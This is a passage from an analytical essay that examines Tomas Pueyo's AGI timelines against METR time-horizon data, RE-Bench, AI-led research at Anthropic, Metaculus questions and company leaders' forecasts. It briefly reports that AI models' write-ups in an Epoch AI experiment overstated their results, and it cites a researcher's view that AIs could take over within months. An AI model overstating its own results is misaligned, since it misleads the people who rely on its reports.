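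A change in pace would matter more. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, as METR (2026) confirmed when it revised its tasks. If that older pace returned, the 50% date would move to January 2028 and the 80% date to December 2028. The expected slowdown in compute could cause this.

The largest doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble research. They have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers, which also makes this kind of work easy to train on. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics for the same reason. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. On that evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research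 is closer to three hours than to 27. Starting from three hours, the 50% date would be about June 2028 if AI improves as fast at real work as it does at METR's tasks.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it improves far more slowly. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at 80% success, and finds the latter 33 and 41 times longer. He had to estimate those horizons from another index of AI ability, so the exact multiples are uncertain. But a growing gap would undermine Pueyo's argument much more than a constant one, which would add only a few doublings.

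### AI against AI researchers

Pueyo thinks the most revealing evidence is a graph from METR's RE-Bench, a test of the ability to do AI research that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a program run faster. Each comes with a weak starting solution, and the score depends on how much the participant improves it. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave the same tasks to agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

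The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours for each task, but the experts scored slightly higher with eight hours. The experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total, split into separate attempts with only the best one counted.

Pueyo describes this as AI beating researchers "in tasks up to 2-4h". But the hours were time budgets, and the tasks were the same at every budget. A person may spend much of the first two hours reading the code, while an agent starts changing it within minutes but soon runs out of good ideas. The graph shows how quickly each side improves with more time, and can't be converted into a time horizon. Pueyo concludes that longer horizons would help AI catch up. That's plausible, since sustained work improves results on both measures, but RE-Bench didn't test it.

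He adds that AI is already improving AI, and cites figures for how much code it writes, including 90% at Anthropic. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that this is weaker evidence than it looks because, as AI takes over the coding, researchers spend their time on other tasks, which start to limit how fast the work goes. If coding took half of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

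Anthropic (2026) provided more direct evidence in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact level.

METR reached a similar conclusion from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at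 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

A small experiment also suggests that newer models help researchers more. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

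AI did much worse when it had to come up with the research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

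METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

These results are compatible with a doubling of speed at Anthropic, where people still choose what to work on and decide whether a result is any good. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and an automated researcher. *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that OpenAI has the intern. The company aims to have the researcher by March 2028. Pueyo's "more practical" definition of AGI requires the researcher, for which there is much less evidence than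 for the intern.

### Can models learn on the job?

When he argues from task length, Pueyo doesn't return to his complaint that LLMs can't learn by doing. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use information from the current task, but it starts the next one without that experience unless someone saves notes for it. A human researcher six months into a job, by contrast, knows the code, the colleagues and the experiments that failed.

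In autumn 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until developers solved continual learning. Wiblin recounts that within two months, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although he could see no progress on continual learning. He attributes this to more data and compute, which had made each step more reliable. Agents therefore became more useful without learning on the job than those people had expected.

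This objection is harder to dismiss when the question is whether AI can replace staff, because METR's human professionals are new to each task. Its time horizons therefore compare AI with someone on their first day. Wiblin thinks a person who knows the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. If AI improves at the rate of METR's trend on work that depends on such experience, it would close a tenfold gap in about a year.

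Better notes may provide some of that experience. Pueyo mentions systems that can take in 100 million tokens at once, or about 750 novels, which is enough for a very long record of past experiments. AI research suits this approach better than most jobs because so much of the work is already in code and written results. It is harder to write down what a researcher learns about which experiments are worth running, and the models of 2026 also did badly at judging this.

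## Forecasts, company leaders and how the dates moved

Pueyo relies on forecasting sites and AI company leaders for his dates. These are the dates in the free text of his posts.

| Post | Forecasters' dates | Pueyo's own summary |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 15 years, or 2038, for the end of the world as we know it | None |
| Mid-2024 | AGI by 2032 | Eight years, in the title |
| January 2025 | Weak AGI by the end of 2026, superintelligence by the end of 2029, AGI in about six years (2031) | One to six years |
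| November 2025 | Weak AGI by the end of 2027, a more demanding AGI in 2033 | "Just a few years" |
| January 2026 | None | One system "might well be AGI" |

The March 2023 heading doesn't name a forecasting question, so 2038 may not be a date for AGI. Later in 2026 Pueyo wrote less about dates. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026), he opens with a security incident involving an OpenAI model and asks whether readers should now be more or less afraid, but gives no new date. *The Dawn of Magic* doesn't give a year for AGI either.

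### The forecasts moved and the message didn't

In January 2025, Pueyo emphasized that forecasters had moved their predicted date for AGI a year earlier in only six months. In his subtitle, he credited "o3, DeepSeek, and Other Cutting-Edge AI Developments". DeepSeek probably explains little of the change, because its R1 model came out only nine days before the post.

By November the forecasts had moved the other way, putting weak AGI a year later and the more demanding AGI about two years later. After ten months of progress, weak AGI was still about two years away, and AGI had gone from six years away to seven or eight. Pueyo doesn't mention the change or name a model release that might explain it. He had treated a one-year move as news when it supported his case, so he should have reported a two-year move against it.

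His ranges are also loose enough that a change of this size could go unnoticed. The January post puts AGI or smarter-than-human AI one to three, one to four, one to five or one to six years away, depending on whose opinion he is summarising.

### What the Metaculus questions ask

Pueyo's dates for weak AGI and the more demanding AGI come from two Metaculus questions. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

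| Weak AGI | More demanding AGI |
|---|---|
| Pass for a person in a typed conversation | Pass for a person during two hours of hostile questioning with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a broad set of exams, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Beat three-quarters of students on the SAT maths exam, reading it from images | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
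| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The model car test brings the second question closer to the usual definition of AGI, because many human tasks are physical. None of the tests measures whether a system can do AI research, which is what Pueyo cares about most.

Some of the weak tests were nearly within reach by 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths and 87.5% on the common-sense sentences. The others could delay a resolution for reasons unrelated to ability. The conversation test refers to the Loebner Prize, which was last held in 2019, and few companies have much reason to teach a chatbot an Atari game from 1984.

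Pueyo is probably right that robotics explains much of the gap between the two dates. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than most, gave his predictions for AI in 2027 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. As Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, but to use robots only for simple jobs such as folding laundry. Assembling a model car with hundreds of small parts is much harder than folding laundry.

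### Why superintelligence seemed to come first

In January 2025, Pueyo presented forecasts of superintelligence by the end of 2029 but AGI only in 2031. He conceded that they "aren't perfectly consistent" but didn't explain why.

One reason is that he seems to have taken the 2031 date from the question that requires a robot to assemble a model car, whereas he counted towards superintelligence from weak AGI, a route that requires no robotic assembly. Forecasters expected weak AGI in two years and superintelligence three years after that, so he added them to get five years.

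The addition itself also makes the date too early. Both numbers are medians, meaning that forecasters saw a 50% chance of a shorter wait and a 50% chance of a longer one. Two medians don't generally add up to the median of the total. As an invented example, suppose each wait is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted. With medians of two and three years, the chance that superintelligence still hasn't arrived after *t* years is

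3 × 2^(−*t*/3) − 2 × 2^(−*t*/2)

This falls to 50% after six years, not five. Superintelligence would then arrive in early 2031, at about the same time as AGI.

### Median and mode

In November 2025, Pueyo gave a median date and a mode, the single most likely date, for each question. For weak AGI, the median was the end of 2027 and the mode was September 2026, "in 10 months!" For the more demanding AGI, the median was 2033 and the mode was April 2029.

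The mode comes first because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. Forecasters can therefore consider one month the most likely and still expect AGI to arrive after it. If the two forecasts were roughly lognormal, a common shape for waiting times, Pueyo's figures imply about a 17% chance of weak AGI before September 2026 and an 18% chance of the demanding kind before April 2029. A reader who remembers the modes will expect AGI years earlier than the forecasters did.

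Pueyo reports both numbers, but he later writes that the markets are "consistent" with researcher-level AI in a matter of years. The weak AGI forecast and both modes fit that claim, but the 2033 median supports it only after he adjusts for robotics.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. He calls Astra "proto-AGI" because public evidence did not yet show that it could produce open-ended invention or outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is the standard OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI.

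### What the company leaders predicted

Pueyo quotes five leaders on when AGI will arrive. Several of them were more cautious than his readers would think.

**Elon Musk**, who founded xAI, expected AGI at the end of 2025 or the beginning of 2026, according to Pueyo. That date has passed, and in early 2026 the leading model completed five-hour software tasks about half the time, far from doing nearly all human cognitive work. Musk had already said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years.

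Pueyo quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but omits the rest of the sentence, which says it could also take much longer. He also quotes Amodei's remark to the podcaster Lex Fridman about getting there in 2026 or 2027. In that interview, Amodei said he didn't fully believe this kind of extrapolation and thought a mild delay was most likely.

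Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Models had met part of that description by late 2026, particularly in mathematics, but they were still weak at coming up with research. His later date, 2027, has not yet passed.

A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted an older prediction against Amodei. In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that something resembling AGI might be two or three years away. But he was describing a system that seems like a well-educated person when you talk to it for an hour, a modest standard that the models of 2026 arguably meet.

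**Sam Altman** of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", but he gave no date. Pueyo later said that Altman expects AGI in 2028. That date probably comes from OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Pueyo seems to have treated as a forecast. When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, Altman warned that the company might completely fail to meet it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that by July 2026 Altman thought the singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces human understanding, had already arrived. An expert quoted in the article replied that a recent security breach didn't prove it.

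**Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that AGI was three to five years away. Pueyo places this forecast after Hassabis's remark that there is "a lot of hype in the area", as if Hassabis were correcting the sceptics. In the interview, he made that remark when asked about companies that might announce AGI in 2025. Two months later, Hassabis said that AI would start moving towards AGI over the next five to ten years. Pueyo quotes the first range in January and the second in November, without mentioning the change.

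**Sundar Pichai**, Google's CEO, told Fridman in June 2025 that AGI would arrive slightly after 2030. Pueyo quotes him fairly, but uses the quotation to support a belief that AGI will "probably" come before 2030. Pichai's prediction and both of Hassabis's are for dates that have not arrived yet.

In January 2025, Pueyo quoted an OpenAI employee who had moved from "this is unproductive hype" to "agi is basically here". That remark also looks premature, because twenty months later the company's president was only welcoming an era.

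### Does the spending show sincere belief?

Pueyo argues that companies wouldn't spend so much, or compete so fiercely, if they thought AGI was 10, 20 or 30 years away. Spending is better evidence of belief than talk, because a company loses the money if it is wrong.

However, Google's parent company planned to invest more than $90 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and the computers inside them, even though Pichai expected AGI after 2030. Pueyo notes that revenue from existing AI products could justify the investment. Fear of a rival could also justify it, since a company that sees a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2030, and expects to lose most of its business if somebody else builds it first, might spend as much as a company that is certain AGI will arrive by then.

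*The case for AGI by 2030* also treats chief executives' forecasts as weak evidence because their jobs reward optimism. Pueyo anticipated this objection and answered that Hassabis works for Google and doesn't need to raise funds. That helps a little, but Google still has shareholders, customers and staff to impress. The five leaders' forecasts also fit the objection, since the three whose companies depended on outside investors gave the earliest dates and the two at Google gave the latest. Five people are too few to show that the need to raise money explains the difference, and optimists may have been more likely to start companies.

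Some people in the AI industry have acted against their own financial interest. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and that Amodei has called on companies to "pace the frontier". Coxon gave up a salary, and slower development could cost Amodei's company sales. Such decisions make it harder to dismiss everyone in the industry as a salesman, but sincere people can still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

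### The people Pueyo leaves out

Neither of the main 2025 posts mentions surveys of AI researchers, who gave much later dates. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites one that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median expert saw a 50% chance that AI could automate all human jobs by 2116.

The survey's results depend heavily on the wording. The answer was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. Both questions also cover physical work. Even so, 2047 is well beyond any forecast Pueyo reports, and he should have told his readers about it.

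The same reader cites superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whose median forecast for AGI was 2081. That figure probably comes from a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what they would have thought in 2025.

Pueyo also leaves out several well-informed people who disagreed with him at the time:

- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still couldn't learn continually or use computers well enough to replace an employee.
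- Erdil argued in 2025 that replacing all remote workers would take until about 2045. He thought AI still lacked several important abilities, that each might require another huge increase in compute, and that automated researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments.
- Gary Marcus, whom Pueyo had read and rejected, argues that language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger won't cure this.

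Sceptics remain in late 2026. Hattiangadi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and think the reckless building of ever larger AI systems is a bigger threat.

### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

The forecasts Pueyo cited in November 2025 were part of a wider shift. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own estimate to around 2030. Patel had spent much of the year arguing that models' inability to learn on the job made them less useful than their test scores suggested.

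The shift reversed within months. In mid-January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her prediction already looked clearly too conservative. METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic then led many others to revise their estimates, which Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The most alarming comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

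In January 2025, Pueyo had passed on a second-hand report that Christiano would raise his estimate of the probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself into superintelligence, from 30% to 50% if AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Models reached that standard in July, but Pueyo didn't mention it in November, though it would have helped his case.

Patel has also changed his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still thinks models' weak learning makes them less productive. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, and Patel reports that neither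 Erdil nor Kokotajlo considers the difference huge.

Pueyo's "few years" therefore looks more plausible in December 2026 than it did when he repeated it in November 2025. He deserves some credit for not following the forecasters when they moved their dates later. But he never explained why readers should discount that change, so it is hard to tell whether he had judged the evidence better than the forecasters or hadn't noticed the change.
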